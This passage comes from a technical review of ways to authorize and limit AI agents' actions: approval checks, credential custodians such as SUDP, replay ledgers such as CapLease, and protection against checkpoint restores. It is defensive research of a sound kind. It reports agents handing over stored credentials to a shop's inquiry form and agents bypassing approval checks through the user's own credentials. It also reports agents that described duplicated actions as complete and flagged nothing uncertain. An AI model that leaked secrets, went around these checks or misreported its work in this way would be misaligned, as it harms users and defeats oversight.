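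Santos-Grueiro objects that the reconstruction used a different policy and a different executing service, which seems a fair reason not to treat 44.5% as CommitGate's failure rate. The attacks also came from *CONTINUITY* (2026), the paper that introduced a third system, and that system stopped all of them. Each system did best on the facts its designers had thought to include. CONTINUITY rechecks the action, the policy and any revocation at the final step, but in Santos-Grueiro's own comparison it accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had reached version 8.

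Many outside services can't check an approval stored elsewhere, though they may accept a condition on a document's version. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) separates services that can check authority and make the change in one transaction from those that can't, and tests the second kind with GitHub. The agent's side can check the approval immediately before it sends a request, but a later revocation can't recall the request. If the outcome is unclear and the service offers no safe way to retry the request or look up its outcome, Matoi records the outcome as unknown and doesn't resend the request.

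Even a good check can't stop changes that bypass it. Peng and Wu exclude direct database writes and administrative scripts from their guarantee unless these follow the same rules. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials. If those credentials allow merging code, the agent can call the code host directly and skip the program that was supposed to check for approval.

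## The view that the agent should hold no reusable credential

One way to stop an agent from bypassing these checks is never to let it have the user's credentials, which also means it can't give them away.

Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, describe tests in which Okta, a company that sells login and identity services, ran OpenClaw on several language models to see how it handled passwords, keys and tokens. It disclosed them in several tests and refused in others. One agent, told only to fill in a shop's inquiry form, put its entire store of credentials in the email field. That agent ran on a model built without the usual safeguards, but agents on Anthropic's Claude models disclosed secrets too. In another test, an agent handed over a refresh token and immediately warned the user to revoke it.

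The report gives no failure rates, and Okta sells products that control what agents can access. But the report's main point, that "Agents can't expose secrets they were never given," doesn't depend on how often agents fail, and it applies to replaying secrets as well as exposing them.

### Holding a secret and using it

A developer can keep an API key, which is a long-lived password for software, in a separate program that adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. The agent then can't leak the key. But a malicious web page could still lead the agent to request a payment, and the program would add the key to that request too.

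*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol to prevent both the leak and the misuse. The paper defines *reusable authority* as the ability to cause more than one operation at a service, using either the secret or anything derived from it that the service accepts. An API key gives an agent reusable authority. So does an access token that works for an hour, even one bound to a cryptographic key, if the agent can use that key.

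Under SUDP, the agent can only propose an operation. The user signs a grant for it, and a *custodian* uses the secret to carry it out. The custodian might be a program on the user's machine, a hosted service or secure hardware. It must be separate from everything the language model's output can influence, including the agent's tools and memory.

### One API call, from setup to payment

Suppose Maria's agent has to pay $500 in rent through a payment company that accepts an ordinary API key.

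Phase I is a one-time setup. Maria registers a *passkey*, a signing key that stays inside her phone and works only after she unlocks the phone. The custodian encrypts the API key with a storage key, K. The phone uses the passkey and a random number to produce a secret value, from which Maria's software derives a wrapping key, W. The custodian encrypts K with W and then erases W. A thief who copies the custodian's disk can't decrypt the API key without Maria's phone.

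In Phase II, the agent makes its usual API call, but with a reference in place of the key. Software outside the agent turns the call into an exact operation:

```
action:    use the payment key; send $500 to account 4471
redeemer:  Maria's custodian
validity:  expires at 10:05; may run once
```

The custodian adds *r*, a fresh random value that it will accept for only a few minutes. Maria's phone shows her the operation. If she approves, the passkey signs this value:

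```
H(label || r || H(operation))
```

H is a hash function, `||` joins the parts, and the label identifies the signature's purpose. The same passkey unlock also recreates W. The phone encrypts the operation, *r*, W and the signature, and sends them to the custodian as the grant. The agent may deliver the grant but can't decrypt it.

The custodian first removes *r* from its list of outstanding values, and refuses the grant if *r* is missing or too old. It then checks the expiry time, recomputes the hash from the operation it received and verifies the signature. If somebody changed the account number after Maria approved, the hash would differ and the signature check would fail, but *r* still could not be used again.

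In Phase III, the custodian uses W to recover K and then the API key. It sends the transfer to the payment company, returns only the result to the agent and erases the keys.

In a test on one machine, a complete call took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test simulated the passkey and left out the time a person needs to read the request, which would be much longer.

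### Four core properties

Yu and colleagues say that a solution must have four properties, even if an attacker controls both the agent and the network:

- **Authorization verifiability.** Every operation traces back to an approval that can be attributed to the user.
- **Operation binding.** An approval for one operation can't cause a different one.
- **Use boundedness.** An operation can't run more often or later than the user allowed.
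- **Confidentiality under requester compromise.** An attacker who takes over the agent doesn't gain the secret or anything derived from it that the service would accept.

Three further properties protect the secret if someone attacks the custodian. SUDP provides two of them, which protect against theft of the custodian's disk and of keys from an earlier rotation period. The third, keeping the custodian's memory secret while it works, needs hardware that shields a running program from the rest of the machine. Without that hardware, hostile code could read the API key when the custodian decrypts it.

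Yu and colleagues prove these results by hand. The proofs assume that the operation includes every detail that affects what the service will do, that Maria's phone displays it faithfully, and that the agent can't add anything afterwards.

The service's reply can still give the agent a secret. If Maria approves a request to create a new API key, the reply may contain that key. Yu and colleagues warn that replies can contain sensitive data, and rely on the approved operation to limit what the agent receives.

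### What the custodian has to remember

Maria's signature, like a signed token, stays valid after use, so the custodian needs its own issuer state to enforce "may run once". This state consists of a list of the fresh values still outstanding and a record of redeemed grants and their remaining uses. The proofs assume that nobody tampers with these records before the grant expires.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a similar gateway and analyzed a model of it with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. When they removed the step that marks an approval as used, each signature still covered exactly the right action, but the same approval could be used more than once.

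Losing the list of fresh values is safer than losing a list of used tokens. If the custodian loses its list, it rejects every unredeemed grant, and Maria has to sign again. A bank that loses its list of used tokens may accept them a second time.

But the custodian keeps a record of grants without recording their purpose. If the agent proposes the rent payment again after a lost reply, the custodian issues a new *r* and Maria gets another approval request on her phone. If she signs, the custodian has a second valid grant, and Maria has formally approved two payments, even if she thought she was approving the same one. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' tests, SUDP blocked reuse of a grant but allowed a new one for an equivalent request.

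If the payment company's reply to the custodian gets lost instead, a fixed idempotency key for each grant would let the custodian resend the request safely, provided the company honors it.

### Revoking and rotating an ordinary API key

The payment company doesn't know about Maria's passkey or grants. It accepts anyone who presents the API key, so revocation can mean several things:

| Change | What stops working | What still works |
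|---|---|---|
| Maria removes a lost phone's passkey | New approvals from that phone | The API key and her other passkeys |
| The custodian changes the encryption keys around the API key | The old encryption keys, for anything stored afterwards | The API key, including any stolen copy |
| The payment company issues a new API key and cancels the old one | Every copy of the old API key | The reference that the agent uses |

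SUDP changes the encryption keys every time the custodian updates its stored secrets. This protects later versions of the store from someone who captured the earlier keys, but doesn't help if that person already has the API key. Only the payment company can make a stolen API key useless. The protocol therefore also requires that the API key be replaced regularly and the old one cancelled, but each operator decides how often, and the service has to support it.

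Replacing the key should at least be easier than replacing a shared refresh token, because the agents have only a reference to the key and none is left with an outdated copy.

### The cost of asking every time

An agent that makes hundreds of calls a day could ask Maria for hundreds of signatures. SUDP lets her approve a list of operations with one signature, or sign a *standing grant* that allows repeated use until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest standing grants for low-risk tasks such as reading an inbox.

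A standing grant restores some of the risk that the protocol removed. The agent still has nothing that the service would accept, but it can cause many operations without asking. The custodian needs W for each operation, so it must either wake Maria's phone every time or keep W for as long as the grant lasts. Keeping W gives an attacker who can read the custodian's memory much longer to find it.

Asking every time can lead to approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Hightower (2026), in a newsletter on AI engineering, reports that people in Anthropic's own study approved 97% of permission prompts and caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The high approval rate may only mean that most commands were harmless, but the low catch rate suggests that people weren't reading carefully.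 These prompts came from a coding agent, and people may be more careful with payments.

Kodathala and colleagues tested floods of approval requests on a simulated person. The attack always succeeded when the number of requests was unlimited, and limits lowered its success rate only to between 45% and 60%. They also simulated a careless approver who accepts 30% of requests without reading them. When the approval screen offered to allow similar actions in the future, an attack that misused this permission succeeded 70% of the time, up from 30%, because one careless tap could cover several later actions. The researchers chose the simulated error rates themselves, so these results don't show how often real people would make such mistakes.

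### When software gives the approval

Yu and colleagues allow the approver to be another agent, which would avoid human fatigue, but they say a suitable software equivalent of the passkey is still an open problem.

Automatic approval is already common in coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a system that sends each tool call to a classifier instead of prompting the user. According to Hightower, the classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the classifier caught more than developers did, again in the company's internal evaluations.

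Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to approve or refuse requests, some of which contained an attack such as a hidden extra recipient. The models caught 30% of the attacks when given only the agent's description, and 98% when given an approval card that trusted software had generated from the actual request. When given the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test used placeholder text in place of a real message.

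A duplicate payment is harder to spot because the request contains no errors. The second rent payment has the right landlord and amount, and it matches Maria's instructions as well as the first did. Kodathala and colleagues' card shows a warning for first-time recipients, so the duplicate might look safer than the original. Maria may remember that she paid this morning, but an automatic approver that sees only the task and the current request cannot detect the earlier payment. It signs again, and the fresh *r* makes the new grant valid.

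Their gateway merges identical retries and allows only one waiting request per session, which should help if the agent repeats itself while Maria is still deciding. Catching a repeat after the payment requires a record like CapLease's ledger. The custodian is well placed to keep one, since every use of the secret passes through it.

### Trusting the custodian

The custodian is an attractive target because it can hold the secrets for many services. To use one API key, the custodian decrypts the whole store containing that key, so hostile code running inside the custodian when Maria pays her rent could also read her other keys.

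Maria also has to trust whatever shows her the operation. A passkey signs the value it receives but doesn't display what that value means. If the custodian also supplies the approval page, a dishonest custodian could show her a $500 rent payment and have her sign something else. Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin to find this attack on their design when they dropped the assumption that the page shows the operation correctly. SUDP requires trusted software on Maria's side to display the operation, which helps only if that software is independent of the custodian.

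Using a phone for confirmation may help if an attacker controls the computer that runs the agent. Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation screen on that computer, but they did not test an attack on the screen itself.

If the custodian goes down, the agent can't use any of the secrets stored there. If Maria loses all her registered passkeys, the custodian can't recover the stored API key, and she has to get a new one from the payment company. The custodian also can't protect the key if she has left a copy in a settings file that the agent can read.

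## Does one approval produce one action when an agent asks again?

Xu and colleagues, who designed CapLease, tested this by making it unclear to agents whether an action had worked. They ran every combination of 282 actions, four kinds of unclear outcome, three model families and three random seeds, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

| Why the outcome was unclear | Runs in which the agent proposed the action again |
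|---|---|
| The service's acknowledgement got lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The service returned an ambiguous result | 31% |
| The agent delegated the work or restarted | 24% |

The overall rate ranged from 36% to 44% across the three families, so no single family accounts for the result.

A repeated proposal does not by itself cause a second payment. An issuer that kept only a list of spent tokens refused the old token every time, but it created a new one for every repeated request. The new tokens were almost inevitable, since such an issuer has no grounds for refusing the request. The 39.8% figure is more informative because it measures how often agents gave the issuer a chance to make this mistake. CapLease and the Server Ledger, the comparison system with the same records but no new token, never created a second permission in these cases, and both allowed every legitimate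 first action.

Li seems to have found almost the opposite in a study of nine models on six simulated services, where frontier models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs with a lost acknowledgement. But Li counted extra effects, not extra requests, and most of the services let agents check the service's records before trying again. Every task also ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve, mostly because of the weaker models.

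Checking also failed when the first request was merely slow, and the same frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice and reported an ordinary success, they duplicated the action in 74% of runs.

### A bad first action and an unwanted second one

Xu and colleagues then compared nine setups on 282 scripted workflows. Each workflow included an external attack, a tool with a falsified safety label, a request whose details changed after approval, a legitimate action and a replay. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are published systems that check whether an agent should be allowed to make a particular tool call. The table shows how often each setup allowed a failure.

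| Setup | Unauthorized first action | Changed details | New authority for a repeat | Same token or grant used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
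| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second and third rows show why a system needs both kinds of control. Suppose a malicious email persuades an agent to send $500 to a stranger. A ledger with no authority check would let the transfer through, because it only prevents the transfer from happening twice. An authority check with no ledger would approve the rent payment because the landlord and the amount are right, and would approve it a second time for the same reason if the agent asked again.

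Progent, PACT and AIRGuard don't keep a count across tokens, so they have no basis for refusing a repeat, and their 100% figures aren't evidence that they are badly built. Their figures for unauthorized first actions are a better measure of how well they do their own job, although Xu and colleagues chose the attacks and ran every system themselves.

### The disputed SUDP result

Xu and colleagues report that SUDP, the protocol in which a custodian holds the user's secrets, refused to use one grant twice but gave each repeated request a new grant based on the same user confirmation. Yu and colleagues, who designed SUDP, could fairly object to this result, because their design requires a new signature over a fresh random value for every grant. They write that they bind a grant to a specific operation, "not to a stored consent reused across token lifetimes". If Maria signs on her phone, a second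 grant means that she has seen and approved a second request.

Both accounts can be right only if something signs the second grant without asking Maria again, so the test must have assumed an approver that does this. SUDP allows one, because the approver can be another agent and the protocol doesn't specify when it should approve a request. Yu and colleagues' security proof even uses an approver that signs every request, because they treat approval policy as a separate matter. In that proof, an attacker wins by getting the custodian to accept a grant that nobody signed, to accept the same random value twice or to exceed a grant's limits. Obtaining two properly signed grants for the same rent payment doesn't count as a win.

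The 100% figure is therefore fair for an automatic approver that signs whenever an agent asks, but misleading for a person approving on a phone. With a person, the result depends on how she responds to the second request, and CapLease would also pay twice if she confirmed twice. In practice, the two systems differ after a lost reply, when SUDP needs a new confirmation from her and CapLease doesn't. A real person would probably bring the figure well below 100%, but neither team tested this.

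The two teams may also have been describing different versions of SUDP. Its current text cites web pages that Yu and colleagues accessed on 18 August 2026, after the CapLease paper came out.

### When two requests are the same action

To count how often an action happens, the issuer must recognize it when the agent describes it differently. Suppose Maria approves a $500 transfer to her landlord, Oak Street Lettings, whose account number is 4471. An agent might send any of these requests:

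| Amount | Payee | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Oak Street Lettings | 500.00 USD to account 4471 |
| $500.00 | account 4471 | 500.00 USD to account 4471 |
| $500.00 | account 4417 | 500.00 USD to account 4417 |

The first two requests have little text in common but would pay the same landlord, while the last two differ by two swapped digits and would pay different people. A program that judged requests by how similar they looked would get both comparisons wrong.

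A standard encoding solves part of the problem. Yu and colleagues suggest RFC 8785, which fixes details such as field order so that the same data always produces the same bytes and hash. But the issuer can't tell from an encoding that Oak Street Lettings owns account 4471. For that, it needs separate rules for each tool and, in this case, a list of trusted payees.

These rules can fail in two ways. In an *evasion*, equivalent requests get different standard forms, so the issuer may treat a repeat as a new action. In a *collision*, different actions get the same form, so the issuer might refuse a payment the user wanted or treat her approval of one payment as covering another.

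Xu and colleagues tested 648 pairs of requests. Rules written for each tool reduced the evasion rate from 13.9% to 0.9%, and no collisions occurred. At 0.9%, an issuer would miss about 900 of every 100,000 reworded repeats, if real rewordings resembled the ones in the test. Each miss could lead to a second payment if the issuer also accepted the old confirmation for the reworded request. An issuer that required the confirmation to match the request would refuse it.

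The 648 pairs contained no collisions, but that result would be consistent with a true collision rate of about 1 in 200 even if they had all been random pairs of different actions.

Agents normally reword a request when they repeat it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that agents restored from a checkpoint write slightly different requests, which servers then treat as new.

An issuer could avoid judging whether two requests are equivalent by accepting only the exact request that the user approved. This is safer but blocks a lot of useful work. *AID-Guard*, another team's protocol for limiting one approval to one effect, includes an exact-match setting, which reduced performance on harmless tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points. In a separate test, a looser setting let agents complete nine or ten more harmless tasks than the exact-match one, and no unsafe effects occurred in 864 runs.

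### When the user wants to pay twice

CapLease relies on Maria's confirmations and their budgets to distinguish a second payment she wants from an accidental repeat. Xu and colleagues tried budgets of one, two, five and ten for each of the 282 actions. The full budget was usable in all 1,128 cases, and the ledger stayed within its limits in all 7,896 tests.

Approving several similar payments together is harder. Suppose a plumber sends Maria two invoices for $500 each, and she approves both with one tap. If the standard form leaves out the invoice number, the two payments have the same form and confirmation. The ledger keeps a single record for both, and with a budget of one, it rejects the second payment as a duplicate.

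Adding the invoice number to the form lets both payments through. But if the agent writes that number differently when it retries, the repeat may look like a third payment. The issuer has to decide for each tool which fields distinguish one action from another, and both including a field and leaving it out will sometimes be wrong.

Maria may also confirm a repeat by mistake if she relies on the agent's account. In Li's main experiment, agents that had duplicated an action reported the task as completed in 90% of cases, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. A confirmation screen should therefore show earlier payments from the ledger, not from the agent's account.

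### Crashes and services that ignore keys

Xu and colleagues injected 12,000 faults to test whether a badly timed crash could make CapLease miscount uses of an authority. With a service that recognized repeated idempotency keys, no used authority became available again, and no action happened twice. Every operation that had started could still be completed, so the ledger wasn't preventing repeats by blocking everything. CapLease and the Server Ledger also had no failures in 28,200 races between two threads.

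The protection added little time on a single system. The three steps finished within 1.41 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and eight workers together handled 4,650 operations a second.

Duplicates appeared when Xu and colleagues switched to a service that ignored the keys. If the system crashed after the service acted but before it recorded the receipt, recovery repeated the action, even though the ledger had stayed within its own limits.

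In Li's simulation, the duplicate rate also depended heavily on whether the services accepted keys. At first, only the billing service and one social platform did. When Li changed the services so that every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs without being told to.

The remaining failures support CapLease's decision to take the key from the ledger rather than the agent. When the first request was slow, agents retried with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries caused duplicates. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries duplicated the action.

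Waiting before checking was slower and less reliable than attaching a key automatically. With delays of 40 seconds to two hours, software that assumed a one-hour limit produced exactly one effect in 84% of runs, and runs averaged about 50 simulated minutes. When every such action accepted a key and software attached it automatically, 94% of runs succeeded and a run took a minute and a half.

However, keys work only while the service remembers them. Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, tested how a scripted refund recovers from lost replies, crashes and changes of permission. They compared four recovery rules with three kinds of service: one that recognizes repeated keys for a limited time, one that only lets callers look up outcomes, and one that offers neither. They ran every case on LangGraph, LangChain's software for long-running agents, and on Temporal, which restarts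 interrupted workflows. The results were the same on both:

| Recovery rule | Runs without a violation, out of 42 | Correctly completed refunds | Refunds left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with a new key | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Check permission, then retry with a new key | 36 | 15 | 6 |
| Retry with the original key | 31 | 16 | 0 |
| Look up the first attempt and never resend | 42 | 21 | 6 |

Another 15 runs under each rule ended in a correct refusal. Retrying with the original key produced too many refunds in nine runs, because the service either didn't recognize keys or had already discarded them. In six runs, including some of those nine, the software retried after losing permission to make refunds. Marla and Bhatnagar point out that their rule against this is stricter than what some protocols guarantee. CapLease appears to be one of those protocols, because it can resend a request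 prepared before the user withdrew her approval.

Never resending was the safest rule and completed the most refunds, but it left six unresolved. In real use, someone would have to check with the service whether the customer had been paid.

### Tools with the wrong label

CapLease protects only actions it recognizes as risky. Xu and colleagues tested it with incorrect information about tools or instructions in 9,584 cases where it should have blocked the action.

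| Error in the trusted information | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A tool that changes something has a read-only label | 97.1% |
| Outside text counts as an instruction from the user | 94.1% |
| The organization's policy is missing | 1.5% |

A wrong label can therefore undo nearly all of the protection. Signing the tool descriptions prevents an attacker from changing them. Xu and colleagues tested descriptions of 74 tools, 27 of them high-risk, from AgentDojo, a standard test of agent security. They hid each risky tool inside a harmless-looking wrapper and, in a separate test, gave it a falsely reassuring label. A system that relied on signed descriptions caught all 27 risky tools in both tests and allowed all 47 harmless tools when they were also wrapped. Systems that judged the wrapped tools by their names or descriptions accepted all 27 risky ones.

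A signature only proves who wrote the label, though, so if the developer wrote the wrong label by mistake, the system will still accept it.

### What agents do after a refusal

A correct refusal can leave the agent stuck. In a test of 100 tasks by Xu and colleagues, agents safely completed only 9 after a plain refusal, 37 after structured feedback about the refusal, and 55 when guided to replan around the reason for it. A system that stops duplicates may therefore still frustrate its users unless it can give the agent something useful, such as the receipt for the first payment.

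Messages to agents can also backfire. Li tested protective software that sent agents a message saying it would check whether an action had already happened before allowing an identical request. In runs with slow requests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then asked a human for help 3% of the time, down from 12%. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the software couldn't detect requests still in progress either.

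### Tests by other teams

No other team appears to have repeated the CapLease experiments. Marla and Bhatnagar couldn't obtain a suitable licensed version of the closest published protocols to run, so they wrote their own recovery rules. Their study supports keeping a durable record, but it used no language model, and the same project produced the rules, the simulated service and the program that checked the results.

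Xu and colleagues' work has a similar limitation. One team chose the 282 actions, wrote the attacks and built the comparisons, and the simulated tools behaved as specified. A real bank might discard a key early, change its software or misreport a payment's status. The many zero results are good evidence that the code follows the design, but they don't give a failure rate for real use. The 39.8% comes from repeated runs of the same 282 actions, so agents doing other work could repeat themselves much more or less often.

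*AID-Guard* provides the best evidence from real services. Its developers, who weren't involved in CapLease, tested their protocol with the payment company Stripe and the email service Resend. All 210 Stripe trials produced the predicted results. Another 80 tests, which included replaced requests, cancellations that overlapped with payments, and crashes, produced no duplicates.

*AID-Guard* also covers replacing a payment with a corrected one, which must have a new key. It keeps both requests under one reservation and doesn't send the second until it has proof that the first had no effect and never will. It retries automatically only with services that can record the approval and the action in one transaction, or that keep the exact result of each request for later retries. With any other service, a payment whose outcome is unclear still counts against the approval, and the agent can't try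 again.

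## Do spent credentials stay spent after a restore?

When Xu and colleagues crashed CapLease, its ledger kept its records. An agent restored from a checkpoint loses all information it gained after the save, which may include the record that it already paid the rent.

### What a checkpoint saves

LangGraph divides an agent's work into steps called nodes, such as a call to the model or a payment. After each round of nodes, it saves a snapshot of the conversation, the results so far and the nodes due to run next. The snapshot covers only what LangGraph manages, so restoring it doesn't change the bank's record of a payment.

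After a crash, the agent restarts from the beginning of the node that was running, not from the line of code where it stopped (LangChain, *Durable execution*). *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) demonstrated how this can lead to a double payment. The agent had a user's approval for one invoice, and a single node both paid the invoice and fetched the receipt. The payment went through but the receipt request failed, so the node never finished, and the latest snapshot still showed an approved invoice awaiting payment. The agent resumed from that snapshot and paid again, and the payment service had no stable key by which to recognize the repeat.

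LangChain advises developers to wrap each such operation in a *task*, whose saved result LangGraph can reuse when it resumes. This would help if the payment task had finished before the receipt request failed. But LangGraph reruns a task that started and didn't finish, including a payment task whose reply got lost. LangChain therefore also recommends idempotency keys or a check for an existing result.

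LangGraph's `async` mode can start the next step while it is still writing the snapshot, so a crash can lose the record of a step that had finished. The `sync` mode is slower because it waits for each snapshot to finish before starting the next step.

Users can also return to an earlier checkpoint on purpose, perhaps to try a different approach. LangChain's *Use time travel* describes two ways to do this. A replay continues from the checkpoint, while a fork changes the saved state first. Both keep the results of nodes before the checkpoint and rerun the later ones, including calls to outside services. A fork leaves the original history on file, so LangGraph may still have a record of the first payment, but the agent on the new branch starts without that record.

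If the user approved the payment after the checkpoint, LangGraph pauses after the restore and asks her again. She might notice something is wrong, or take the prompt for a glitch and approve a second payment. If she approved before the checkpoint, her approval is part of the saved state, and the agent can pay without asking her again.

### A new identifier for an old payment

A bank that checks for repeated transfer references should catch the second payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by connecting Anthropic's Claude Code, running on the Qwen3-32B model, to a simulated bank that refused any transfer whose reference it had already received. The agent chose the reference, and the checkpoint came just before the transfer.

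All 10 restored runs produced a duplicate transfer, compared with none of the 10 runs without a checkpoint. Each time, the restored agent made up a new reference, and the bank treated the transfer as new.

Ten runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result is almost inevitable with this kind of reference. The reference was a UUID, a long identifier that software generates so that no two are alike, and an agent that has forgotten the first one can't produce it again. The runs without a checkpoint suggest that the restore caused the duplicates, and that the model wasn't just prone to paying twice.

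Telling the model to build the reference from the payment details wouldn't reliably fix this. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model can give different output for the same input even with its randomness setting at zero, because the graphics processors that run it can round numbers differently.

Ordinary code can compute the key instead. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends deriving it from the operation's inputs by a fixed rule, so that a retry with the same inputs gets the same key. But a restored agent might change the payment's memo from "March rent" to "Rent for March", which would change the key if the memo is one of the inputs. Two identical payments that the user does want would also get the same key, so the bank would answer the second request with the receipt for the first.

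CapLease's key is a hash of three things that the model doesn't write:

```
k = H(record identifier || slot number || tool)
```

The record identifier belongs to the ledger's entry for this approval, and the slot number shows which permitted use this is. Rewording the request therefore doesn't change the key.

| Source of the key | Key after a restore |
|---|---|
| The model makes one up after the checkpoint | Different |
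| The model made one up before the checkpoint | The same, if the agent uses the saved one |
| Code hashes the request | The same only if every input is the same |
| The ledger derives it from the approval | The same |

Li suggests that the software around the agent assign one key to each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies on a retry. Li's tests covered agents that were still running. For a restored agent, the software would have to store those keys outside the checkpoint, or the restore would erase any key assigned since the save.

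### A used approval that returns

Zheng and colleagues call the repeated payment *action replay*. The other failure they describe is *authority resurrection*, in which a used token reappears in the agent's restored memory.

In one example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. The agent receives a single-use token and deletes the data. Someone then restores the agent to its state just after the approval, so it holds the token again and has no memory of using it. If it is next told to delete a different customer's data, it may present the old token for that deletion.

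A simulated approval service that checked only the token's signature accepted a reused token in both attempts, while a service that kept a record of used tokens accepted none. The test was very small, but a larger one would probably give the same result, because a signature can't show that a token has been used.

The token in the example also evidently didn't specify which customer's data the agent could delete. A token tied to one customer would have prevented the second deletion even if the service kept no record of used tokens, though it wouldn't stop an exact repeat of a payment.

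Zheng and colleagues also looked at 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or misplaced actions in all of them. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit, for instance, warns developers that rewinding a session can't undo its external effects. But some of the reports involved causes other than restores, such as parallel agents or a message delivered twice. The reports therefore show that duplicate actions are a common complaint, but not how many come from restores.

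### How often restores go wrong

Wu and colleagues propose a general requirement called *execution continuity*. Whatever an agent carries across a restore, including approvals, test results and assumptions, must be consistent with some valid, uninterrupted run. The double payment violates this requirement because no such run would pay twice under that one approval. The violation occurred even though the checkpoint was accurate and LangGraph restored it correctly.

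Wu and colleagues tested how often restores break this requirement by running 347 tasks from two standard collections, TerminalBench and AgentBench, on each of five agent frameworks, for a total of 1,735 runs. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for five kinds of failure. A run could have more than one kind.

| What went wrong after the restore | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
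| Something the agent needed was outside the checkpoint and no longer matched it | 1,166 | 67.2% |
| The restored parts came from different moments | 489 | 28.2% |
| The outside world had changed since the save | 198 | 11.4% |
| The agent took a different path in a way that mattered | 1,174 | 67.7% |
| An outside effect remained, but the agent had no record of it | 40 | 2.3% |

Only the cases in the last row can lead to double payments. Wu and colleagues attribute the low figure of 2.3% mainly to the tasks, most of which involved local files, databases or simulated environments and left no lasting effect on an outside service. We can therefore infer very little from it about agents that send money or email. The researchers also checked the results by hand and found that their software had missed about a tenth of these cases.

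The two figures near 67% probably overstate the security risk, because Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could make the task fail or change its outcome as relevant to security. Many of these differences might do no harm. Still, the fourth row supports Zheng and colleagues' argument that a restored agent often does something different the second time. All the runs used one model, DeepSeek-v4.

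Saving more of the machine helps with only some of these failures. E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud machines, saves all of a machine's files and memory, including its running programs. It had no failures of the first two kinds, but in 55 of its 347 runs the outside world had changed, and in 175 the agent took a different path.

A valid permission can be applied to the wrong target if something outside the agent changes. In another of Wu and colleagues' demonstrations, a user authorized the coding agent Cline to set up mail forwarding on a test mailbox. The mail service later switched to her real mailbox. After a restore, Cline repeated the pending step, and the service applied the forwarding rule to her real mail.

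Reordering the steps doesn't solve the payment problem. If an agent pays before saving, a crash between the two steps can make it pay again. If it saves first, the crash can leave a payment marked as done when it was never made. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows, forcing a failure between the steps each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first. These aren't everyday failure rates, because every run had a crash at the worst moment. CapLease's "prepared" state avoids having to choose between the two orders.

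### A log that the restore doesn't touch

The remedy Zheng and colleagues propose, also called ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools. It logs every irreversible action, including the tool, the arguments and the branch of the agent's history. Restoring the agent leaves the log as it was. When the restored agent tries to act, a small language model compares the new request with the log, and one of three things happens:

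1. If the request means the same as one in the log, ACRFence returns the old result and doesn't contact the service.
2. If it means something different, such as a payment to another person, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The agent can continue only on an explicit new branch.
3. If the request reuses a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the call.

The second rule exists because people often restore an agent so that it will do something different. If the agent can open the new branch on its own, a mistaken comparison could still lead to a second payment.

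The comparison is the least certain part. The model is supposed to ignore details that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that show what the user wants, such as the amount and the recipient. This is the canonicalization problem again, except that developers rely on a model's judgment instead of writing rules for each tool. The model can still miss a repeat or confuse two different payments. If it mistook April's rent for March's, ACRFence would return the old receipt and April's rent would go unpaid. Somebody could also word a request to mislead the model.

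Zheng and colleagues acknowledge these risks. They hadn't built ACRFence when they published the paper, so there are no figures for how often its model would be wrong or how much delay it would add.

There is better evidence for the log than for the model. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a preprint by a researcher who didn't work on CapLease, tested a ledger kept outside the model together with a simulated service that recognized repeated keys. In 200 pairs of trials involving a crash or a repeated request, the full system never repeated an action, while each of three simpler systems repeated 117 actions.

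When Xu turned off the step that queries the service for an action's outcome, there were still no duplicates, but after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the system could not determine whether the action had taken place. ACRFence would have the same problem if a crash came after a bank had made a payment but before the log had stored the bank's reply, because there would be no stored result to return.

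These trials reused 96 recorded model responses, so they didn't test whether the ledger could recognize a request that a restored agent had reworded. The full system also handled only about a seventh as many operations as one with no safeguards.

### When the issuer goes back

A restored agent can do only limited harm as long as the issuer and the executing service still have records of what it did. But they keep those records in databases, which operators sometimes have to restore from backups.

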